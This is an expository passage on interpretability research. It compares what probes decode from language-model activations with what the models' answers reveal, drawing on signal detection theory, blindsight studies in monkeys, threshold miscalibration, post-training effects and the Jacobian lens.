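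The position of the probe made a large difference. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford". On trivia questions, probes at the answer itself reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.71 at the last token of the reply. The best measure based on output scores reached 0.75. A researcher who probed only the last token would have concluded that the activations held less information than the output.

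Orgad and colleagues write that a model may encode the correct answer and still generate an incorrect one. Their evidence, like that of Gekhman and colleagues, comes from activations recorded after an answer is in the text. It shows that the model processes right and wrong answers differently once it has them, but not that the right answer was present in the activations when the model was about to write the wrong one. Similarly, a student may recognise the right option in a multiple-choice test without being able to recall it unaided.

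### Token probabilities and direct questions

A model's token probabilities can also disagree with its answers to direct questions. Both are outputs, so comparing them doesn't require looking inside the model. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared them in six models, including three from the GPT-3 family. For example, they checked whether a model gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked it which of the two words was more likely to come next.

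Across tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, measuring probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model questions. The two measures agreed less the further a task was from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. They suggested that if language models have both a competence and a performance, the probabilities reflect competence and the answers reflect performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to language models, because more time helps a person correct a slip but does not help a model. Hu and Levy replied that models do correct some errors when the prompt contains examples or when they write out their reasoning first.

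Critics also objected to the probabilities themselves, since no single threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A grammatical sentence about something odd may be less probable than an ungrammatical one about the weather. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. Comparing two sentences that differ only in grammar can therefore be informative even if no general threshold exists.

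By 2025 the difference in accuracy had become less of an issue. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models and found high accuracy both from asking the models and from measuring their probabilities. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than a nearly identical model did. A model can therefore answer grammar questions well without drawing on any special access to its own probabilities.

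In every setting of the hidden-knowledge study, by contrast, asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than measuring the probability that it would write that answer. The model almost never wrote "Volvo Buses", for example, but when asked whether that answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98. The results probably differ because the studies compared different kinds of candidates. Two sentences that differ by one verb are easy to compare by probability, but the probability of a factual answer also depends on how common its wording is. Neither method is always more sensitive, so researchers who claim that knowledge is hidden from the output have to show that neither method reveals it.

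### What the probe itself may have learned

The non-linear Othello probes might have learned the rules of the game themselves, and other probes could also learn their tasks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can learn by themselves. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be class 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

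| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are similarly accurate on parts of speech, but the large non-linear probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective, perhaps because each word's identity is easier to recover from the first.

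*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. Researchers can design controls that are closer to the problem they are studying. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a chain of written reasoning would help a model recover the answer when researchers inserted them. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263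 for the other.

High selectivity, measured against a control task with random labels, shows that a probe did not simply memorise, but the probe may still have found a different property that usually accompanies the intended one. In the logic study, a probe without access to the premises still separated valid from invalid conclusions fairly well, and random labels would not have exposed this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the activations encode the intended property.

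Negated sentences exposed such a problem in truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true from false statements often failed when the statements contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is universal* (2024), which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose one internal feature is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. Another is +1 when the things mentioned belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 when they do not, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The two features always agree on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on these may simply add them. "Paris is not in France" scores −1 because it is false and +1 because Paris and France belong together, for a total of 0. "Paris is not in Japan" scores +1 because it is true and −1 because Paris and Japan do not belong together, which also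 totals 0, so the probe cannot tell the two sentences apart.

Training the probes on both affirmative and negated sentences fixes this, because only the first feature then matches all the labels. Bürger and colleagues found directions of roughly this kind in several models, and probes that used them generalized much better to negated sentences. So the early failures showed that the probes had mixed the signal for truth with something else, not that the models lacked such a signal.

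A probe that handles negation may still fail on a new subject. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten sets of questions and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a measure computed from the model's output scores. When they did, it was mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This is weak support for one general signal of truth, and it leaves Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition for belief unmet.

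### Decoding the path not taken

The activations depend entirely on the text, so a probe may recover something that could be worked out from the text alone. A baseline without access to the activations can test for this. *Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) used one in a study of whether a language model encodes the path it does not choose. The study was inspired by Johnson and Redish's finding that when a rat was at a difficult fork in a maze, the location decoded from its hippocampus ran ahead of the animal, sometimes along one path and then the other.

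The model, Gemma 4 31B, read the rules of a small network of states and chose between actions A and B, each of which led down a different branch. Sion recorded the model's activations just before it answered. A probe then had to identify which of six states lay two steps along the rejected branch, and had to be right in two versions of the same problem. Random guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

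Sion fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 293 unseen pairs. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. A probe score of 0.15 would have looked impressive compared with random guessing, but it would still have been lower than the baseline's.

The probe's failure did not show that the information was absent either. In follow-up tests, the same kind of probe, which compared the activations with a fixed vector for each state's name taken out of context, could not even identify names printed in the prompt. When Sion instead represented each name by the model's activations where the name occurs in the prompt, a probe scored 0.688 on pairs. But each network had only two states at that depth, so a probe that identified the state on the chosen branch could find the other by elimination. A control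 that did this scored 0.818.

Sion then redesigned the task. The rejected branch now split into two paths, one ending in a reward and the other in nothing, and the two versions of each problem put the reward on opposite paths. The model's choice was the same in both versions. The activations for the candidate names were also the same, because the changed rules came later in the text. A decoder that used only the choice and those activations had to give the same answer for both versions, so its average accuracy could not exceed 50%.

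This time Sion first checked that the probe could detect information that should be present. The probe identified the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and the rewarded path on that branch 75.6% of the time. For the rejected branch it was right 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. When the changed rules came before the candidate names, so that the names' activations could differ too, it reached 70.3%. Sion treats these later results as exploratory and does not conclude that the model ignores the path it rejects. They are still more informative than the first result because the probe had passed sensitivity tests.

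### From decoding to use

Memorised labels cannot explain the hidden-knowledge results, since the probes were linear and were tested on questions outside their training data. The models' activations distinguish many right answers from wrong ones, and on these questions did so better than the three output scores. It is less certain how much of that advantage comes from the model's knowledge and how much from the wording of the answers. The result also shows only what the activations encode, not whether the model uses that information when it answers.

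This comparison cannot show that a model uses the decoded information, because it looks for cases where the internal measure is more accurate than the output. Panzeri and colleagues treat a trial on which the decoder is right and the animal is wrong as evidence against the animal having read out the signal. Similarly, the less a decodable fact shows in a model's answer, the less evidence there is that the model used it for that answer. Sion cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately decoded properties that a model did not need for its task. The information may also affect the scores for YES and NO without changing the answer, because the threshold between them is in the wrong place.

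Researchers could test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model now gives right answers that it had missed. Gekhman and colleagues mention earlier studies that steered models to correct answers in roughly this way. But a probe finds the direction that best separates the researchers' labels, and the later layers may respond to a different one. Similarly, in the two-neuron example, the brain used the difference between the firing times, although the colour was in their sum. A very large shift, like the tenfold increase in the Golden Gate Bridge feature, may also create a state that hardly ever occurs naturally. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each imposed pattern of activity according to how often it occurs without intervention.

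## Why encoded information can fail to reach the answer

The model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems may have given valid and invalid conclusions the same scores, so that nothing in its output depended on validity. Or it may have scored YES above NO for every conclusion, but by a larger margin for valid ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two cases.

### Sensitivity and criterion

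Suppose someone has to say whether a faint light appeared. On each trial, their eyes and brain supply some evidence for a light, and the amount varies by chance. Trials with a light produce more evidence on average, but some produce less than some trials without one. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the evidence follows a normal curve for each kind of trial, and the two curves are equally wide. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. The person says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

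Researchers can estimate sensitivity from the hit rate H, the share of lights that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of blanks that get one:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. An observer who says yes to 84% of lights and 16% of blanks has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious observer who says yes to 50% of lights and 2.3% of blanks has a d′ of 0 − (−2), also about 2. The two observers separate lights from blanks equally well, but if half the trials contain a light, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%.

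In a forced choice, a light appears on every trial in one of two places, and the observer has to say where. Picking the place with more evidence requires no criterion. The cautious observer would be right about 92% of the time, despite missing half of the lights in the yes/no task. The two tasks can therefore disagree even when the observer has exactly the same information in both. (Restricting a language model to the tokens YES and NO is also called a forced choice, but the model judges one conclusion at a time, so psychologists would class it as a yes/no task.)

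The share of correct forced choices equals the AUC, the measure that researchers also use for probes. For normal curves of equal width, this gives

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Moving the criterion changes the hits and false alarms but not the AUC, because it does not affect which of two trials has more evidence.

### Lights that monkeys located and then classed as blanks

In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can point to a light there when pressed to guess. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes a suspicion that response bias can produce the same pattern, since a very cautious patient would deny seeing a light but still guess its position well.

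In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for blindsight in monkeys that lacked V1 on one side of the brain, a loss that affects vision in the opposite half of the visual field. The monkeys first had to touch the place on a screen where a light had flashed. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) reports that they were right more than 90% of the time even in the affected half. According to *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996), the monkeys then learned, with lights in the normal half, to press a separate panel when no light had appeared. When the researchers later flashed lights in the affected half, the monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel. In a follow-up, *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight*, Cowey and Stoerig (1997) found the same in all three of their monkeys, with lights bright enough for the monkeys to locate almost perfectly.

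Allen-Hermanson points out that the result is odd, because touching the light would still have earned a reward. Mole and Kelly suggest that the second task was harder. The monkeys also had to remember what to do when nothing appeared, and this may have narrowed their attention to the normal side. Allen-Hermanson doubts that damage to V1 would cause such a problem with memory and attention, but agrees that researchers should test both abilities with the same stimulus.

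In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques that lacked V1 on the left side. The monkeys did a forced-choice task and a yes/no task in the same sessions, with identical lights. In the forced-choice task, they looked towards one of two places. In the yes/no task, they looked at the light if there was one and otherwise kept their eyes still. As a control, the researchers showed very faint lights in the normal half of the visual field.

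| Monkey and lights | Correct in forced choice (%) | Expected hits in yes/no task (%) | Actual hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, affected half | 93.8 | 87.6 | 50.6 |
| A, affected half | 92.4 | 84.8 | 58.3 |
| T, faint lights in normal half | 83.3 | 66.6 | 70.0 |
| A, faint lights in normal half | 91.2 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The expected hits assume that a monkey either identifies the target or guesses. On that assumption, Monkey T scored 93.8% by identifying 87.6% of the lights and guessing correctly on half of the rest. It found the faint lights about as often as this predicts, but missed many more lights in the affected half than predicted.

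These figures could reflect reluctance to answer "yes". To test this, Yoshida and Isa varied the share of trials that contained a light, which changed how willing the monkeys were to respond, and estimated sensitivity from the hits and false alarms. In the affected half, sensitivity was clearly lower in the yes/no task than in the forced choice. For faint lights in the normal half, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the tasks. The monkeys also leaned towards "yes" in the affected half, so excessive caution cannot explain the lights they missed.

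The problem therefore seems to lie in the readout. The information was good enough to direct the monkeys' eyes to a place, but it was only partly available for deciding whether anything was there. The study tested only two monkeys, and they answered "no" by doing nothing, so the two answers were not equivalent actions. But a misplaced criterion alone would not have produced this result.

### A cue that speeds or slows the same response

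Information can also affect a response in the opposite direction from the one the task requires. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, had monkeys look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before it appeared, a square flashed on the opposite side as a cue, for either 17 or 400 milliseconds. According to Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, the monkeys were faster after the long cue, because they had learned that the target would be on the other side, but slower after the short cue, because it drew their attention to the wrong side. People showed the same pattern, and reported seeing the long cue but not the short one.

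The short cue hindered the monkeys, whereas a weaker version of the same signal should only have helped them less. This suggests that information about the cue's position reached the process that shifts attention automatically but not the one that applied the learned rule. The monkeys' failure to apply the rule therefore does not show that they missed the cue.

Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys have both unconscious processing and a form of visual awareness like that of people. Gutfreund objects that this is circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a person also has similar experiences. People's reports show what the pattern of responses means only in people. The objection is good, but it does not affect the narrower conclusion that the monkeys registered the position of the short cue.

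### A threshold 4.6 standard deviations out of place

In the logic study, the evidence is the answer margin and the criterion is a margin of zero. Villuri and colleagues found that every margin was positive, so the model always gave the same answer, but valid conclusions tended to have larger margins. The margin had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. The token probabilities therefore distinguished valid from invalid conclusions fairly well, even though the written answers did not.

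The equal-width normal curves show how accurate the model could have been. An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of √2 × 1.21, or about 1.71, and Villuri and colleagues measured 1.72 directly. A threshold halfway between the two peaks would be 0.86 standard deviations from each. About 80% of each curve would lie on the correct side, so the model would get about 80% of the problems right.

Instead, the margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. That standard deviation is for all the margins together, and on these curves it is about 1.3 times the standard deviation within each class. The average margin for invalid conclusions was therefore still about five within-class standard deviations above the threshold. On these curves, fewer than one invalid conclusion in a million would get a NO.

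Villuri and colleagues then replaced zero with a threshold of about 2.93, so that the answer counted as YES only if YES was at least roughly 19 times as probable as NO. They chose this number using 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%, close to the 80% that the curves predict. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled answers, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid, which someone with a single conclusion to check would not know.

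Worked examples had much the same effect. With four of them in the prompt, the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. The AUC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem mostly to have corrected the margins' offset from the threshold without making the model much better at logic. When the model could write out its reasoning at length, its accuracy reached 90.2%, more than a better threshold could achieve, so the written steps probably added some real computation.

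The right threshold also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tested five models in 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy was lower when the margins were further from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC of the margin varied much less. A poor score on such a test may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability to separate valid from invalid conclusions.

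Larger models from the same family had little trouble with the threshold:

| Measure | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The smallest model was biased towards YES before post-training. Its base version had margins 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold, while the 4-billion-parameter base model's margins were close to it. Training the model to please people therefore cannot be the original cause of the bias.

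The margins also show that information related to validity affects the model's output, although part of this effect may still come from how plausible a conclusion sounds. The researchers reduced that problem for the probe by using invalid conclusions that only swapped roles, like "the nurse called the doctor" in place of "the doctor called the nurse". On these, a probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so the activations encode something about how the conclusion relates to the premises.

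### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be uninformative.

| Reason | Does the answer margin separate the classes? | Does a probe? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | No | Yes | Read or change the activations |
| Absent | No | No | None, as there is nothing to recover |

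The model's last step computes the margin by weighting the final activations, and those weights may leave out information that a probe finds. Calling this information "concealed" does not imply any intention to hide it.

The logic task is mainly a case of miscalibration. The probe did better than the margin by only 0.076 in the smallest model and by about 0.01 in the larger ones. The activations still offered some gain, since a probe trained on other forms of argument gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

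To test for the other cases, the researchers built a maze task. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5.

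The smallest model answered YES to every maze problem. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the model had not computed the endpoint. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. These shorter paths are the closest case to concealment in the study, but the probe was still far from perfect and the margin was slightly better than chance.

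A model with 1.7 billion weights was again mostly miscalibrated. It got 52.5% of the maze problems right, although its margin had an AUC of 0.799. Under the normal curves, that AUC corresponds to 72% accuracy with a centred threshold, and the researchers reached 70.9% by moving the threshold.

Absence is the hardest of the three to establish because a different probe might still find the information. The low scores on the long paths are more convincing evidence of absence because the same method found a signal on the short ones.

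All of these tests gave the model a conclusion or a position to judge. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves, the case for probing activations was much weaker. Two other language models graded the conclusions, and probes seemed to predict which were right, but a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted this better. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. Many wrong answers were fragments, recognisable from the text alone.

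Poor grading can also make a probe look better than it is. If a program marks answers as correct for containing certain keywords, the labels depend partly on wording, and a probe that detects the wording will appear to detect correctness. In this study, the effect persisted when the probes were tested on new kinds of problem. Claims of hidden knowledge that rest on answers already in the text therefore need a comparison with the visible features of those answers, although this result does not show that such claims are false.

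### Answers that run backwards

When Villuri and colleagues replaced the answer words with arbitrary letters, B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, the margins of some larger models reversed. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03. Its margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, and moving the threshold left its accuracy at about 50%.

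Moving a threshold is the same as adding one number b to every margin. If an invalid conclusion has a larger margin than a valid one, it still does afterwards:

m(invalid) + b > m(valid) + b exactly when m(invalid) > m(valid)

The AUC therefore stays the same, and if it was below 0.5, d′ stays negative. Suppose a model has to tell AI texts from human texts, and its d′ is −1. With the threshold halfway between the peaks, it labels 31% of the AI texts and 69% of the human texts "AI". If the threshold rises by 1.5 standard deviations, these figures fall to 2% and 16%. At any threshold, the model labels a larger share of human texts than of AI texts "AI", so with equal numbers of both, its accuracy can't exceed 50%, which it reaches only by giving every text the same answer. Random noise can't explain a reliably negative d′ either, since it only pulls sensitivity towards zero.

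In *Represented but misread* (2026), the psychologist Jochen Laubrock found many such reversals with ordinary answer words. Laubrock compared six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, to their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages, 103 passages from a local newspaper and 238 summaries of textbook chapters, all in German. The margin was the log-probability of the German word for "AI" minus that of the word for "human".

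Probes separated the human and AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so the useful clues were mostly ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The models' margins often failed to reflect these clues. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages, so a random AI passage had a higher margin for "AI" than a random human one only 24% of the time.

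In most conditions the models also gave nearly every text the same answer. Someone who saw only these answers might suspect a misplaced threshold and correct it, but for a model with a negative d′ this would lower accuracy to below 50%. Laubrock raises these reversals as an objection to the threshold account of Villuri and colleagues. The two studies are compatible, because a model can have a misplaced threshold on one task and a reversed margin on another, or both on the same task. However, a reversed margin fits none of the three reasons in the table, because the information is present and reaches the margin, but with the wrong sign.

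Reversing the answers would correct such a case only if someone already knew they were reversed. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on the chats and +0.68 on the textbook summaries, so reversing all its answers would improve its results on the chats but worsen them on the summaries.

The models seem to have relied on the wrong clues. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and a formal style as signs of AI, but the AI messages in the chats were less formal than the students' because the models that wrote them had instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most of the models' judgments, which suggests that part of the problem was a correctable mistake about what AI text looks like.

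### What post-training changes

The post-trained model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons using identical prompts. Averaged over the six model families, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). This average decline was not consistent across prompt wordings in most comparisons, since only 8 of the 18 showed it under all three wordings that Laubrock tried.

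To check that sensitivity and criterion also come apart in language models, Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI, much as Yoshida and Isa changed how often a light appeared. The higher figure made the models readier to answer "AI" wherever their answers could still change, while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. An ideal judge would add

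ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

to every margin. The base models added between 0.18 and 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models added between 3.67 and 10.93. Post-training therefore changed how strongly a remark in the prompt moved the answers, as well as how well the answers separated the texts.

Post-training improved the models' answers on a different task. Laubrock asked them whether negated statements about geography were true, such as that a certain Indian city is not in China. Probes perfectly separated true statements from false ones in every base model, giving a d′ of 4.54, the highest value possible with that number of statements.

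| Model | Base model's answers (d′) | Post-trained model's answers (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 may have ignored the word "not". In both models, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, as it would if it was detecting only whether a city and a country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly.

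Laubrock also tested where these changes occur by copying activations from one version of a model into another while both processed the same prompt. In the authorship task, the prompt gave the text before the question. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of +0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Halfway through the layers, replacing the base model's activations for the text with those of the fine-tuned model changed nothing. Replacing its activations for the question lowered its d′ to −0.42, and copying the base model's activations for the question into the fine-tuned model raised its d′ to +0.41. At this depth, the difference therefore lay in what the model had taken from the text by the time it processed the question.

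However, post-training sometimes changes the encoding too. In earlier layers of Apertus, the activations for the text also carried part of the difference. With negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement to the base model, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes the statement.

Laubrock then tested whether training data can determine the direction of a readout. Laubrock trained several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. For some copies, the training data also included about 2,000 questions about whether a person or an AI had written German news articles, with either correct or random answers.

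| Test texts | No questions added (d′) | Correct answers (d′) | Random answers (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Giving the model correct answers about news made it much better at judging whether AI or humans wrote newspaper passages and textbook summaries, but worse than chance at judging chat messages. Probes could still separate AI chats from human ones about as well as before, so the model had not lost the information. Laubrock argues that the model had learned to rely on features that distinguish AI news from human news, and that these features indicate the opposite in chats.

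This explanation can be tested on individual messages. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's activations for news articles, then applied it to the chats. The probe, too, was wrong more often than right. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the margins of the models trained on correct answers, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random answers. Classifiers based on the words of the news articles predicted the margins less well. The added training thus seems to have connected the answer to information the base model already encoded, including on texts where that information was misleading.

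The experiment does not explain why ordinary post-training made the judgments worse. The official version declined on the newspaper passages and textbook summaries, but the copies that received only the 20,000 conversations, about 2% of OLMo 2's original fine-tuning data, did not. A search of the full data found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false but none to judge whether a text was by an AI. The true-or-false requests are consistent with the improvement on negated statements, but researchers would have to remove conversations and retrain the model to find out which ones caused either change.

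## Concepts a model holds and uses without writing them

In the authorship study, the models encoded useful information that their answers reflected badly or not at all. In other cases, a model uses a concept to reach the right answer but never writes it. For example, to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, one must first think of a spider, but the answer is only "eight". Psychologists have two tests of whether a subject can hold information in this way and act on it, and researchers have recently adapted both for language models.

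### Bridging a gap and resisting a response

In the simplest kind of conditioning, a puff of air hits the eye while a tone is still sounding, and the subject learns to blink at the tone. In trace conditioning, the tone stops a second or two before the puff. When the puff comes, nothing in the surroundings shows that there was a tone, so the subject can connect the two only if some internal trace of the tone has lasted.

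Clark and Squire linked this difference to awareness in 1998. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), take such research to show that conditioning can occur without conscious access when signal and outcome overlap, but requires it when there is a gap between them. Conscious access here means that information is available for report, reasoning and deliberate control. Rabbits can't tell us whether they noticed the connection, as people can, so their success is direct evidence of a lasting trace but not of awareness.

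An exclusion task sets deliberate control against an automatic response. Suppose people read a list containing the word "market" and later have to complete "mar__". Under one instruction they should use a word from the list if they can, and under the other they should use any word that was not on it. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby used the difference between the two conditions to separate deliberate from automatic memory:

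inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R)

R is the probability that a person deliberately recalls the word, and A is the probability that it comes to mind automatically. If people write "market" 60% of the time under the first instruction and 20% under the second, R is 0.4 and A is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The calculation assumes that deliberate and automatic recall are independent, which may not be true.

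Exclusion is a demanding test because a habit alone would produce the forbidden response. To avoid "market" reliably, people have to know which word to avoid and use that knowledge to override their first impulse. Persaud and Cowey used an exclusion task in 2008 to argue that blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision, because someone may be able to point to a light they deny seeing but not to deliberately choose the place where it did not appear.

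### A lens made from later words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper presents the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so.

The method starts from a very small change to the activations at one layer and position. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, and with them the scores of possible next tokens, at that position and at every later one. A Jacobian is a table of the sizes of these effects. In any single text, the effects depend on the subject. A push towards "spider" might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs and of "dusty" in a story about an attic. The researchers therefore average the table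 over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Averaging weakens the effects that are peculiar to one text and keeps those that occur across many. To read a vector h, the researchers replace all the later layers with this one table and then carry out the model's usual last step:

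lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The norm function rescales the vector, and W turns it into one score per token. Ranking the scores gives a list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The interesting words appear in the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they just show the next token.

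Unlike a probe, the J-lens needs no labelled examples of a concept. An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

Researchers can also use the directions to exchange one concept for another:

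h(new) = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions for the two concepts, c is the amount of each in the activations, and σ swaps the two amounts. If a vector contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new vector contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and is otherwise unchanged.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is expected because the method selects directions by their effect on words. A more informative test compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. The researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and made swaps with each.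 Swaps with the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

### Thinking of fruit while copying a sentence

The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The copy contained nothing about fruit. But partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" over a range of layers, and "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared. In the last few layers, "edly" replaced them, which was the rest of the word the model was writing. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" at successively later layers.

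The numbers are better evidence than the fruit, because "citrus fruits" was in the prompt and could have made "orange" more prominent by association. "Nine" was in neither the prompt nor the copied sentence, and the model needed it only as a step towards seven.

The evidence that the model was following the instruction to concentrate is weaker. In further tests, merely mentioning the topic or the sum brought the target into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it. Better evidence of control comes from prompts that described the topic as irrelevant to the task. The target then appeared much less often than after a mere mention, though still more often than when the prompt left the topic out. Telling the model not to think about something did little to keep it out of the J-space, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

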